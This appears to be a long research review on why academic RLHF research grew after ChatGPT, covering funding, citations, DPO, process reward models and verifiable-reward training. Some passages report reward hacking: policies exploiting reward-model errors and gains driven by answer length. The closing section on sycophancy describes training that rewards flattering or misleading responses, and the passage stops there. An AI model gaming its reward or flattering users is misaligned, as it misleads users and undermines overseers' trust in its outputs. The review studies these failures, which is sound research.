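The clearest example of direct pressure comes from a company, Hugging Face. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers can handle human language. One of them, Nazneen Rajani, worked at Hugging Face and had just given a keynote at EMNLP, a leading NLP conference held about a week after ChatGPT's release. A few days later Thom Wolf, a co-founder of the company and Rajani's manager, called to say that Hugging Face had fired some of its researchers and that the rest would have to work on either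 pretraining or post-training. Rajani described post-training as making a base model follow instructions, as ChatGPT does. Until then, most of the company's researchers had worked on whatever they wanted.

Hugging Face's managers reorganized the research team about two weeks after ChatGPT came out. New results can't easily explain that timing, because the managers could have read about InstructGPT in March. The company's staff later developed the TRL software and trained Zephyr, both of which academics used, so ChatGPT's fame probably also influenced universities through the tools that companies made in response to it. However, the account of the reorganization is one person's memory of events more than two years earlier, and post-training includes supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF.

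Lambert was also at Hugging Face. His doctoral work at the University of California, Berkeley, was on robotics and reinforcement learning, according to a speaker biography from AI Engineer. He then helped build Hugging Face's RLHF research team, and later led post-training at the Allen Institute for AI. He has since founded an AI laboratory, according to *Nathan Lambert*, a profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme. RLHF was clearly good for his career, though people whose RLHF projects failed are less likely to have published biographies. His background also suggests that RLHF in particular might have attracted people because ChatGPT raised the value of a skill that reinforcement learning researchers already had.

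University researchers said they feared becoming irrelevant. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI recalled that everyone at EMNLP was asking, "What is there that we can work on?" Thomas McCoy of Yale University said ChatGPT had made whole types of research uninteresting or impractical for academics, whereas a rival's paper usually ends only one project. At the University of Pennsylvania, Christopher Callison-Burch saw doctoral students form support groups. One of Ray Mooney's students at the University of Texas thought about dropping out because the important work might now be happening in industry. Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues also wrote in *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2024) that ChatGPT and similar systems had caused an "existential crisis" for many NLP researchers.

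Fear doesn't explain why people chose RLHF, though it can explain why they left their old topics. Callison-Burch had a similar crisis in 2020, when GPT-3 did in one attempt what some of his students had spent years on, but few academics turned to RLHF then. Some students also distrusted the trend. Julie Kallini, who started a doctorate in 2023, told Quanta Magazine that she had focused on the fundamentals of machine learning because it seemed unwise to specialize only in trends that might not last.

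### Jobs, grants and internships

Companies were attracting AI researchers long before ChatGPT. According to MIT Sloan's summary, a 2023 study in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that 21% of new AI doctoral graduates from North American universities went into industry in 2004, and almost 70% did in 2020. It also found that, over roughly the same period, the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% to 38%.

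Spending was even more one-sided. In 2021, US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion. Most of the companies' money did not fund research that a university could have done, so these figures overstate the gap in research funding. But doctoral students in 2021 already had good reason to learn what companies wanted, and few chose to work on RLHF.

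Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023), in *The Elephant in the Room*, measured these ties within NLP. They searched 78,187 papers for authors from the 100 largest listed technology companies and found that the share of papers with such an author rose from 5% in 2017 to 14% in 2022. They also picked one author from each paper at ACL 2022, the field's main conference, and looked for that person's CV and web pages. The table shows how many of those with information online had ever received support from a company.

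| | All | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty with a company grant or award | 66% | 72% | 69% | 38% |
| Students with a company internship or scholarship | 74% | 81% | 75% | 65% |

These percentages may be too high or too low, because researchers decide what to put on their CVs. Abdalla and colleagues also counted grants and awards together, so a gift of computing time couldn't be told apart from cash. The list of companies they used to search papers left out OpenAI and Hugging Face, which were not publicly traded.

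The timing of this money is a bigger problem for the salience view. Two-thirds of these faculty members had already received company funding by 2022, when RLHF was still a small subject. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences to identify their funders. The share with industry funding grew from less than 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Company funding was therefore not rising sharply just before the wave of RLHF papers. It could explain the wave only if companies gave more after ChatGPT or directed their grants towards chat assistants, and neither study has data from after 2022.

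The evidence on joint authorship is better. Movva and colleagues found 2,084 language-model papers written by universities and companies together, 55% of all the companies' papers. They ranked topics in three groups of papers (joint, company-only and university-only) by how much more common each topic was in the group than in the whole sample. The joint papers' ranking was similar to the company-only ranking (a correlation of 0.66, where 1 means identical order) and almost the reverse of the university-only ranking (−0.87). Part of that contrast is arithmetic, because when one group writes more than average about a topic, the others together must write less than average about it.

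Movva and colleagues suggest that many joint papers came from student interns, whose employers probably had more say over the topic. Students may also have been more likely to apply to companies whose topics they already liked. Joint work can't account for most of the growth, because university output was growing faster than company output. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta together contributed to 19.3% of language-model papers from 2018 to 2022 but only 13.0% in 2023. The ratio of university papers to company papers rose from 2.3 to 3.3.

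The evidence on pay is the weakest. Rajani's account and Lambert's career show that employers wanted people with post-training skills, but not how much employers offered to pay them.

### Citations and reviewers

Work connected with companies gets more attention. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) cites an estimate that AI articles involving companies receive about twice as many citations as others. Movva and colleagues found that 30 of the 50 most cited language-model papers of 2023 had a company author, although companies contributed to only 27% of all papers that year. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12% of industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with no funding. But companies can afford larger experiments and may fund people who were already successful, so a university group could not count on the same benefit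 just from choosing a company's topic.

Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, tried to separate the effect of a fashionable venue on citations from the effect of a paper's content. He matched NLP papers at general machine learning conferences with the most similar papers from the same year at NLP conferences. The machine learning conference papers had about 75% more citations, and about 118% more when he compared papers by the same author.

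New researchers have increasingly published at machine learning conferences. Among people who had written at least three NLP papers as first author, Jurgens found that the share whose first three papers appeared mostly at these conferences rose from 5% of those who started in 2019 to 21% of those who started in 2024. He doesn't claim that the choice of conference causes the extra citations. Because he compared papers on similar subjects, his estimates also can't show whether a paper on RLHF would have gained more citations than one on translation. His findings do suggest that new researchers respond to rewards.

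Reviewers can also push researchers towards a popular method. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 NLP researchers for about an hour each between November 2022 and May 2023, while the field was reacting to ChatGPT. About two-thirds worked in academia, mostly in North America, and all had at least three publications, so the study offers little evidence about newcomers.

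The interviewees described a cycle that begins when many researchers apply an important paper's method to one task after another, which one interviewee called "following the bandwagon". Most thought this work had low status, but it was easy and likely to succeed, and some had done it early in their careers as insurance against riskier projects. When the easy improvements run out, researchers turn to the method's faults and costs. The many DPO variants of 2024, which were quick to write and test, fit the first part of this cycle well.

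One interviewee said that anyone who tried to break with the current approach would get bad reviews, "and that's fatal these days". More interviewees complained that reviewers were now mostly junior, and some said the pressure to publish made harsh reviews more common. Another recalled that reviewers used to accept that Google's system would be better than an academic's, but now expected academics to match it. Such reviewers would probably want a new assistant compared with ChatGPT, which would give academics a reason to use OpenAI's methods.

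However, researchers also followed one another before any chatbot was famous. In 2021, 46.7% of papers in the main archive of NLP research cited BERT, a language model that Google had released in 2018 and that was not a famous consumer product. Anna Rogers, now at the IT University of Copenhagen, told Quanta Magazine that her group had decided it would have to work on BERT "because that's what's trending".

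BERT was also free to download. GPT-3 excited many researchers at least as much, but it was available only through a paid service. Sam Bowman, then at New York University, recalled that other academics frowned on papers mainly about GPT-3. This supports the access view, because academics took up a popular model more readily when they could examine and train it themselves.

### Why RLHF and not another topic

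Nearly all of this evidence is about AI or language research in general. The table shows how far each source covers RLHF.

| Source | Subject | Data up to | Coverage of RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study that MIT Sloan describes | AI research | 2021 | No separate figures |
| Abdalla and colleagues | NLP research | 2022 | No separate figures |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | AI research | 2022 | No separate figures |
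| Gururaja and colleagues | NLP research | May 2023 | Not a theme of the interviews |
| Movva and colleagues | Language-model research | September 2023 | Part of one topic out of 40 |
| Quanta Magazine | NLP researchers' experiences | 2025 | One account of a move to post-training |
| Jurgens | NLP research | 2026 | An example of a topic |

Movva and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect on RLHF. Their topic "Human Feedback & Interaction" grew from 0.7% of language-model papers before 2023 to 2.8% in the first eight months of 2023, making it the third-fastest-growing of the 40 topics. Because its share quadrupled, the general boom in language-model research can't explain all of its growth. But the topic also includes studies of how people use computers, so some of the increase may be unrelated to training on preferences.

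Applications of language models and ChatGPT grew even faster, from 0.9% to 7.2%. Newcomers made up half of first authors in 2023, up from 41% in 2022, and they wrote more about applications, images and the natural sciences than experienced authors did. About 43% of these new first authors had no earlier paper of any kind on arXiv, so many were probably students. The fame of chat assistants seems to have led most newcomers to use language models as a tool in their own subjects, and far fewer to study RLHF.

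The same thing happened in fields where RLHF mattered little. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) covers three leading software engineering conferences. Papers on AI accounted for 93.1% of the increase in the conferences' average yearly output between 2018–2022 and 2023–2025. At one of them, the number of papers on other subjects fell by more than the number of AI papers rose.

The salience view can reasonably explain why some people chose RLHF. Hugging Face's researchers had to choose between pretraining and post-training. A university group that wanted to build an assistant faced much the same choice, but it could seldom afford to pretrain a competitive model, which left post-training. OpenAI had named RLHF as the method when it announced ChatGPT, and Lambert, in his preface, calls RLHF "the crucial added technique" that turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT. This explanation works only once groups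 had capable models to train, so it also relies on the access view.

### Fame as evidence

Following a famous product can be rational. A few dozen contractors had judged InstructGPT, but millions of people used ChatGPT, and some of them tried to make it misbehave. No academic group could have run such a test, and researchers who changed their minds because ChatGPT succeeded were responding to a result as well as to its fame.

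How much they should have changed their minds depends on how likely ChatGPT's success would have been without RLHF. Suppose a researcher initially thinks RLHF is equally likely to add a lot to an assistant or a little. If it adds a lot, the researcher expects a product like ChatGPT to succeed 80% of the time. If it adds little, a good base model and a free web page might still give the product a 60% chance. Seeing it succeed should then raise the researcher's confidence that RLHF adds a lot only from 50% to 57%. If that 60% chance were 10% instead, confidence should rise to 89%. Christiano's opinion of ChatGPT was closer to the first case, and Habryka's to the second.

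In 2023 many companies thought instruction tuning was enough, so they evidently did not treat ChatGPT as strong evidence for RLHF, the method OpenAI named in its announcement. They wanted a product like ChatGPT and looked for the cheapest way to make one. Their doubts about RLHF are good evidence that they did not blindly copy OpenAI's methods, but they may still have chosen their goal because of ChatGPT's fame.

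Academics, unlike companies, could also gain from those doubts. A company that paid for human comparisons needed them to improve its product, whereas an academic could publish a paper whether or not RLHF helped. *LIMA* and the first DPO paper became well known for doing without reinforcement learning. Because RLHF was famous, academics had reason to criticize and simplify it as well as use it, so their interest could grow even while companies hesitated to adopt it.

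## Testing the three explanations against dated events

A researcher who took up RLHF in late 2023 had published results to build on, open models and data, and a famous product to cite. Because all three conditions were present, that researcher's choice doesn't help us decide between the three explanations. The useful cases are those in which one or two of the conditions were missing.

Taken strictly, the three explanations predict different patterns in such cases. If results mattered most, papers should have increased within months of a convincing experiment, even when the method was obscure and hard to try. If access mattered most, there should have been few papers until outsiders could get data, weights and software, and growth soon afterwards, with or without a famous product. If fame mattered most, papers should have increased only after a well-known product appeared, and the new work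 should have concentrated on the method its makers credited.

The table shows which conditions held after each event and how academics responded.

| Event | Results | Access | Fame | Academic response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 paper on games and robots | Yes, but not in language | Yes | No | Small |
| Summaries paper, September 2020 | Yes, on one task | Partial | No | Small |
| InstructGPT paper, March 2022 | Yes, on many tasks | Poor, then partial | No | Growth on the existing trend |
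| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Nothing new published | Partial | Yes | No visible change by mid-February |
| LLaMA, February 2023 | Yes | Much better | Yes | Fast growth |
| DPO (May 2023) with UltraFeedback (October 2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many variants in 2024 |

The 2017 paper is the clearest case of results and access without fame. The code was free and an Atari run cost about $60, so the strict results and access views both predict a wave of research, but none came. This favours the salience view only weakly, because the missing condition may have been usefulness rather than fame. Many researchers who trained simulated robots already had a reward formula that worked, and language researchers, who lacked one, had no evidence yet that the method would help them.

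The last two events can't distinguish between the three explanations, because all three conditions held by then. Research on language models in general was also growing quickly. Khanbayov and Kurban contrast the sudden jump in language-model papers after 2022 with the smooth growth of reinforcement learning throughout, but they decline to say what caused either pattern.

### Results without fame, March to November 2022

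Between the InstructGPT paper and ChatGPT, there were strong published results but no famous product. Academics had poor access to data and models at first, but this improved in the spring, when Anthropic released its preference comparisons and Meta released OPT.

Papers take time to write, so any test has to allow for a delay. Experienced teams could be quick. Hugging Face posted Zephyr about a month after its base model came out, and the Stanford group posted DPO about two months after the release of the Pythia models it used for dialogue. A student new to the subject would need longer. If the usual delay is two to six months, papers prompted by InstructGPT should have started to appear between May and September 2022, well before ChatGPT.

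Some work on the method appeared before ChatGPT, including the RL4LMs toolkit in October 2022. But in the sample by Kirk and colleagues, the number of human-feedback papers roughly doubled in 2022, just as it had in 2021. Under the strict results view, the trend should have changed in 2022, and it didn't, although the sample has only 23 papers from that year and could easily miss a modest response.

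Large companies provide another test because they had enough money and models. DeepMind built two RLHF systems before ChatGPT, with help from people who had already worked on the method. Meta had large models and could have hired labelers in 2022, but it didn't release its first chat models trained with RLHF until July 2023. Limited access can't explain Meta's delay, but doubts about the results or the lack of a rival product to match might.

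### Fame without good open models, December 2022 to February 2023

ChatGPT had been famous for about 12 weeks when Meta released LLaMA. Kirk and colleagues found three human-feedback papers from the first seven weeks of 2023, or about two a month, the same as the average rate in 2022. Taken at face value, this counts against the salience view.

The period is too short for that conclusion. With a delay of two to six months, the first papers prompted by ChatGPT would have appeared between the end of January and the end of May 2023. Most papers posted before LLaMA's release must have been started before ChatGPT came out, and most papers that ChatGPT prompted appeared after LLaMA's release.

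Decisions to start work are better evidence than finished papers because they involve no delay. Hugging Face moved its researchers to pretraining and post-training in December 2022, when there was no new open model to prompt the move. The OpenAssistant volunteers had produced a large dataset by April 2023, so their project probably also began before LLaMA was released. Both examples suggest that fame could lead groups to start work without better models, but neither group was at a university.

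### A comparison case: grading mathematics step by step

OpenAI also published a strong result that had public data but was not tied to a famous product. In May 2023, the same month as the first DPO paper, it released *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman and colleagues. Most reward models for mathematics scored a solution only on whether it reached the right answer. Lightman's team trained a process reward model, which scores each step of the solution.

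People labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions that GPT-4 had written to 12,000 problems. OpenAI then had a model write many solutions to each new problem and kept the one whose steps scored best. This method solved 78.2% of a sample from MATH, a set of competition problems. It was not full RLHF, because OpenAI did not use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. OpenAI published the labels for others to use.

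Step grading spread slowly despite a strong result and a large public dataset, which suggests that these were not enough. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes 23 later methods or datasets for producing step labels. By the dates in its references, 1 is from 2023, 3 are from 2024 and 19 are from 2025. Surveys favour recent work, so these counts exaggerate the late rise. Even so, step grading spread more slowly than DPO, which appeared in the same month as Lightman's paper and already had many variants by the end of 2024.

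*AutoPRM*, posted in February 2024, was one of the early followers. Its annotators looked for the first serious error in each solution, then labeled the steps before it correct and the rest incorrect. OpenAI's labels were public, but the team collected its own because it was also working on school arithmetic and commonsense questions, which OpenAI's labels did not cover.

That points to an explanation other than fame. OpenAI's labels covered one kind of problem and the mistakes of one private model, so they may have been a poor match for the weaker models that academics used. New human labels were expensive. *Rewarding Progress* says in its abstract that collecting them for every step is not scalable, and that training on automatic labels had brought only limited gains. DPO had neither problem, since it used ordinary comparisons and needed little compute.

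The case is good evidence against the strict results view, and it shows that a large public dataset is not enough to start a wave of research. It is weaker evidence for the salience view, because step grading differed from RLHF in both cost and fame.

Its later growth is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI drew wide attention to mathematical reasoning in September 2024 with its o1 model. *PRMBench* (January 2025), a test for step-grading models, cites several such models from 2024. One is credited to an "o1 Team", a name that recalls OpenAI's model.

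### Rewards that a program can check

OpenAI's o1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it used reinforcement learning to train this behaviour, but it did not release the weights or a usable recipe. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with comparable performance, along with its weights and an outline of its training. Lambert describes o1 and R1 as the first successful models of this kind and says the whole industry soon prioritised such models.

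Both relied on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). When the model answers a mathematics problem, a program compares the result with the known answer. When the model writes code, a program runs tests on it. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Training samples several answers to each question, makes the correct ones more likely, and returns to the same questions many times.

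The name comes from *Tülu 3*, which Lambert and others at the Allen Institute for AI published in November 2024. They first planned to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards, but changed the name because a program can check attempts at many tasks that have no single right answer, such as programming problems.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains how checking answers with a program differs from grading steps with a process reward model. A process reward model is learned, so a policy can exploit its mistakes, as with any reward model. A program that checks answers has no learned preferences to exploit, although a careless test may still accept bad code.

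R1 used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same question. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) gives the formula:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. The table shows the result when a model writes eight answers to one problem.

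| Correct answers | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

A rare success on a hard problem produces a large update to the model, as does a rare failure on an easy one. If the model's answers to a problem are all right or all wrong, it learns nothing from that problem. Lambert reports that many teams therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves 20 to 80% of the time.

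GRPO replaces PPO's value function with the group's average reward. *Relax* (2026) explains that this cuts memory use and simplifies training. When a program judges the answers, the reward model is also unnecessary, which leaves two of PPO's four networks. Several teams in 2025 also dropped the KL penalty, partly because checkable rewards are harder to over-optimize, and then needed only the policy.

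Reinforcement learning had therefore become cheaper for small groups, and it needed no human labels. Training a leading model was still expensive. According to Lambert, DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours for R1's reinforcement learning, about 5% of what it had used to pretrain the base model. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $294,000.

### Between o1 and R1

For four months after o1's release, reasoning models were famous and had shown results, but outsiders didn't know how to build one. The strict access view predicts that academics would have done little work on them until R1 came out, while the other two explanations predict an early rush.

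Academics and nonprofit researchers did start work, but in different directions. *Tülu 3* used PPO to reward correct answers on about 10,000 prompts. *PRMBench* tested the grading of individual reasoning steps. R1 turned out not to need such grading, because its main rewards checked only the final answer and the format. Fame was apparently enough to attract researchers to reasoning, but they could not agree on a method without a recipe.

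Some of this work built on earlier research. According to Lambert, STaR and TRICE had used known answers to improve a model's reasoning in 2022 and 2023, but did not scale up as R1 did. Xue and colleagues found that the number of papers using the MATH problems had risen sharply since 2023. The *Tülu 3* team may well have begun before o1 came out, so its paper may not be a response to o1.

Researchers converged on GRPO very quickly after R1. Du and colleagues found that by early 2025, about 65% of the reinforcement learning papers that Hugging Face users picked out had GRPO as a keyword. A full public replication of R1's approach, with weights and data, followed on 31 March, about ten weeks after R1. Lambert's table of notable reasoning reports from 2025 lists 26, including R1. Of these, 24 came with open weights, but only 10 with all or most of their data. Most were from companies.

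R1's openness may not have caused this, because R1 was also very famous, and four months is within the normal delay between starting a project and posting it. Some of the papers from early 2025 must have been projects that o1 had prompted. R1 was also less open than its reputation suggests. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that many details needed to reproduce R1's reasoning remained undisclosed, and that the best design for the algorithm and rewards was still unclear.

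The history of GRPO is a better test. DeepSeek published the algorithm in early 2024, in a paper on mathematics. Anyone could have used it from then on, but it became the usual choice only after R1, about a year later.

Technical superiority probably doesn't explain that change. *Recent reasoning research*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, says that GRPO is "not a special RL algorithm". GRPO derives from PPO and calculates advantages in almost the same way as an older method called RLOO, and many leading laboratories were not using it. Training on several answers to one question suited reasoning well, but RLOO also trains this way.

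Researchers seem to have chosen GRPO because R1 used it. That supports the salience view, although R1 was also much stronger evidence that the algorithm worked on a large model. Copying a proven system's exact recipe is sensible for a group that can't afford many failed runs.

The groups that copied it also had better tools than their predecessors had in 2022. Lambert names TRL, OpenRLHF, Open Instruct and veRL as software that could already run this kind of training, much of it built on earlier RLHF work. This helps explain why the second wave needed only weeks or months. Base models had also improved, and he cites several sources that suggest reasoning training became practical only with the leading models from about 2024 onwards. An academic who tried GRPO on an older model might have seen little benefit.

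### The fall in RLHF's share

In Du and colleagues' sample, RLHF accounted for about 25% of reinforcement learning papers in mid-2024, but GRPO and RLVR then rapidly displaced it. Among papers on language models more broadly, RLHF and DPO also declined relative to methods for reasoning.

The GRPO algorithm accepts any numerical reward, including one from a reward model trained on people's choices, so a paper can have both keywords. Those percentages therefore don't mean that GRPO replaced human feedback in most research. The size of the decline also depends on how RLHF is defined. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) calls RLVR "a variant of RLHF" with rewards of 1 or 0, and by that definition RLHF hardly declined.

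RLHF's share could also have fallen while the number of RLHF papers rose, because reinforcement learning as a whole was growing and became the largest topic in Du's sample by mid-2025.

Conference papers show no collapse in research on human preferences. In the data from Xue and colleagues, reasoning and preference alignment had each passed 200 papers a year by 2025. Many of those papers were probably finished before R1 could influence them.

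Later evidence comes from ICLR 2026, for which papers were due in September 2025. PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) counts 941 papers on reasoning or on using more computation to answer (42% of the conference's language-model papers) and 503 on alignment, RLHF or preference optimization (22%), though a paper can belong to both groups. Reasoning had become the more common subject, but many papers still studied alignment and preferences.

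The two methods also do different jobs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes RLVR as the dominant approach for building reasoning models and agents, and preference training as the way to make models helpful and safe. No program can check, for example, whether a reply to a worried user is kind. DeepSeek used both methods for R1, combining checkable rewards with reward models for general preferences in the last stage of training.

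All three explanations can account for the move to RLVR. RLVR had produced impressive results, it required no human labels and used less memory, and two famous models were trained with it. The move is therefore a poor test of which explanation is right, even though it is the best documented shift.

The speed of the decline is only weak evidence for the salience view, even though fashions end quickly. In Du's data, the median topic took eight months to reach its highest share and only one month to fall to half of it. But the analysis includes topics with as few as 15 papers, and the best month for such a small topic is often a matter of chance, so a drop the next month would be expected even if nobody had lost interest. RLHF had also been prominent for much longer than eight months, so it doesn't look like a typical short fashion.

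### Data that could decide between them

The most useful addition would be a monthly count of RLHF preprints from 2021 to 2023, with university papers separated from company papers. It would need to include papers that used other names for the method, and to be compared with a matching count of all language-model papers. A rise in the summer of 2022 would support the results view. Even with monthly counts, it would be hard to separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of LLaMA, because the two releases were only 12 weeks apart and projects vary in length by more than that.

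Records of when people started work would avoid this problem. Anthropic's comparisons have been public since April 2022, so monthly downloads of that dataset could show when interest changed while the data stayed the same. A jump in December 2022 would suggest ChatGPT's fame was the cause, and a jump in March 2023 would suggest LLaMA was. The dates of the first commits in projects' public code would provide similar evidence, at least for groups that published their full history.

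Differences between universities could also help test these explanations. In 2022, some had enough computing power to train models of several billion parameters, while others had to wait for methods that needed less. If access was the main obstacle, the better-equipped groups should have begun months before the others. That explanation would be hard to defend if all the groups began in the winter after ChatGPT.

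## What the academic work added and how much of it was alignment research

Academics drawn to RLHF by the evidence should have studied its faults as well as tried to raise scores. Some did so early, and by the end of 2023 they had published a long survey of the method's weaknesses and an experiment that traced most of its benefit to longer answers. Others then built public tests of reward models. But academics also put much effort into small changes to DPO, which they often tested on a few benchmarks with AI judges.

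### Methods and tests that companies used

DPO is the clearest academic contribution to company practice. Besides Llama 3 and Nemotron, models trained with it include Alibaba's Qwen-Chat and Stability AI's StableLM, according to *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024). Companies' statements about its value are mixed. In statements quoted in Lambert's newsletter post *How RLHF works, part 2* (2024), Meta wrote that preference training with PPO and DPO had greatly improved Llama 3's reasoning and coding, because a model can sometimes produce the right reasoning without reliably selecting it, while the Qwen team wrote that DPO raised scores in human evaluations but lowered them on benchmarks. All these companies release model weights, so they may not be typical of companies that keep their models private.

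Academics also made reward models easier to test. Researchers had usually judged a reward model by training a policy against it and rating the policy's answers. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this method is expensive and noisy. It also relies on human approval in both training and evaluation, so answers that fool people the first time can fool them again.

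RewardBench, released in March 2024, tests the reward model itself. Each of its 2,985 items has a prompt, a good answer and a worse one, which often has a verifiable flaw such as a bug in a program. The reward model passes an item if it scores the good answer higher, so guessing gives 50%. The best of more than 80 models scored 89.0 overall but only 76.8 on a section of trick questions and subtly different instructions.

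The same test works for DPO models, because the change in an answer's probability during training serves as a reward. DPO, the most popular academic method, did poorly on test sets from older preference data. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model scored 97.5% on ordinary chat but averaged only 52.8% on these sets, close to guessing. The best reward model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 74.3%.

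According to another of Lambert's posts, *RLHF roundup* (2024), people at Apple, Google, NVIDIA and three other companies used RewardBench, and within months the best scores passed 90%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version, on which models scored about 20 points lower. Scores on it correlated strongly with how well reward models worked in practice. But Malik and colleagues acknowledged that reward models had improved less than the tests, and that simpler methods such as DPO reportedly still worked better in many cases.

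### Problems that better engineering cannot fix

The survey by Casper and colleagues has 32 authors, most of them at universities such as MIT, Berkeley, ETH Zurich and Cambridge. They sorted RLHF's problems by the step in which each arises. They called a problem tractable if a better version of RLHF could deal with it, and fundamental if solving it would require a different method. The table counts the problems of each kind.

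| Where the problem arises | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6 | 4 |
| Reward model | 1 | 4 |
| Policy | 4 | 2 |
| Training the reward model and policy together | 2 | 0 |

Casper and colleagues admitted that the boundary between fundamental problems and others is loose, but they classed four of the five problems with reward models as fundamental. The exception was the difficulty of evaluating reward models, which RewardBench later addressed.

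One fundamental problem is that people judge difficult work badly. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, even with unlimited time to check them. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help if labelers keep missing the same errors.

Comparisons also don't record how much better one answer is than another. In an example from the survey, one type of answer is always worth 1 to an evaluator. Another type is worth 10, but the evaluator recognizes this only 40% of the time and otherwise considers it worthless. The evaluator's ratings of the second type average 4, but the first type wins 60% of comparisons, so a reward model trained on those comparisons scores the first type higher.

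Another fundamental problem is using one score for people who want different things. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer brief answers and 40% prefer detailed ones. The Bradley-Terry formula then scores brief answers 0.41 points higher. If the starting model writes both kinds equally often, the best policy with β at 1 gives brief answers 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, the value used for Zephyr, it gives them 98% of the time, so the minority almost never gets the detailed answers it prefers.

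Casper and colleagues warn that the majority's preferences prevail when groups disagree. They also cite a 2016 proof that pairwise choices alone can't reveal a mixture of reward functions, so collecting more of the same data would not separate the groups. Tuning models to individuals would help, but it can't align one system with groups whose views conflict.

The survey organized scattered findings and identified which problems would remain after better engineering. It offered no new experiments, and some of its main evidence came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Casper and colleagues also proposed that companies disclose, publicly or to auditors, how they choose evaluators and handle disagreement. The pursuit of higher scores doesn't easily explain that proposal, though RLHF's fame also gave academics a reason to criticize it.

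### Longer answers and small variants

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and Xu, 2023) found that the rise in reward during RLHF came largely from longer answers in three settings. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning. Singhal and Xu traced the problem mainly to reward models, which learned a preference for length from the data. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found a strong correlation between length and reward in 4,000 answers scored by a reward model trained on Anthropic's comparisons.

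Some of the gains that academics had reported from RLHF may therefore have had little to do with better content. But *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often like detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, so the right correlation between length and reward may not be zero.

Attempts to remove reward models' preference for length can also go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had five reward models choose between a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem and a correct one that was either about 170 words long or padded to nearly 480. Padding should have made no difference. An older reward model from OpenAssistant chose the correct answer more often when it was padded, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove this preference, chose it less often when it was padded.

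Fein and colleagues reduced both errors without retraining the models. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal activity on padded and unpadded answers, then removed that component before the model produced its score. The five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Style can distort results, as length can. *How RLHF works, part 2* explains that GPT-4's bias toward its own style led the winning answers in many public preference datasets to resemble those of OpenAI's models, and preference training made that style more likely. In the post, Lambert dismissed papers in which 7-billion-parameter models beat GPT-4 on AI-judged tests, and called some published scores "obviously meaningless". But he also thought style had real value. Starling Beta, a model trained with PPO, gave longer answers than the model it started from and rose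 10 places on Chatbot Arena, where people judge the answers.

New DPO variants kept appearing after careful tests had found little benefit in earlier ones. *PORT* (2024) tuned IPO, KTO and ORPO separately on school arithmetic, and the resulting models solved 55 to 56% of problems, against 59% for plain DPO. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, also used school arithmetic, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times each with DPO and 19 variants. With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant by chance, so Li used a threshold of 0.26%. No variant beat DPO by that standard, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

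Those results did not hold for larger models or harder problems. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored highest, at 85.8% to DPO's 83.9%, so a group that could afford only the small model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the larger one. On the small model, five training methods differed by up to 19 points on school arithmetic but by only 0.54 points on competition mathematics.

Academic methods also seem to have lagged behind company practice. In *RLHF roundup*, Lambert reported that prominent friends in the field considered open software for large-scale RLHF largely broken, and he agreed that it was out of touch with industry techniques. In February 2025 he still described industry post-training as very different from what academic papers and open models showed. Outsiders can't easily check this, because companies keep most of their human preference data and many of their methods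 private. If he is right, academics were often refining a simplified version of the process, and companies had little reason to adopt their refinements.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Casper and colleagues explain that RLHF can encourage it because a reward model learns what people approve of rather than what is true or good for them. Training can therefore reward responses that flatter or mislead a labeler.

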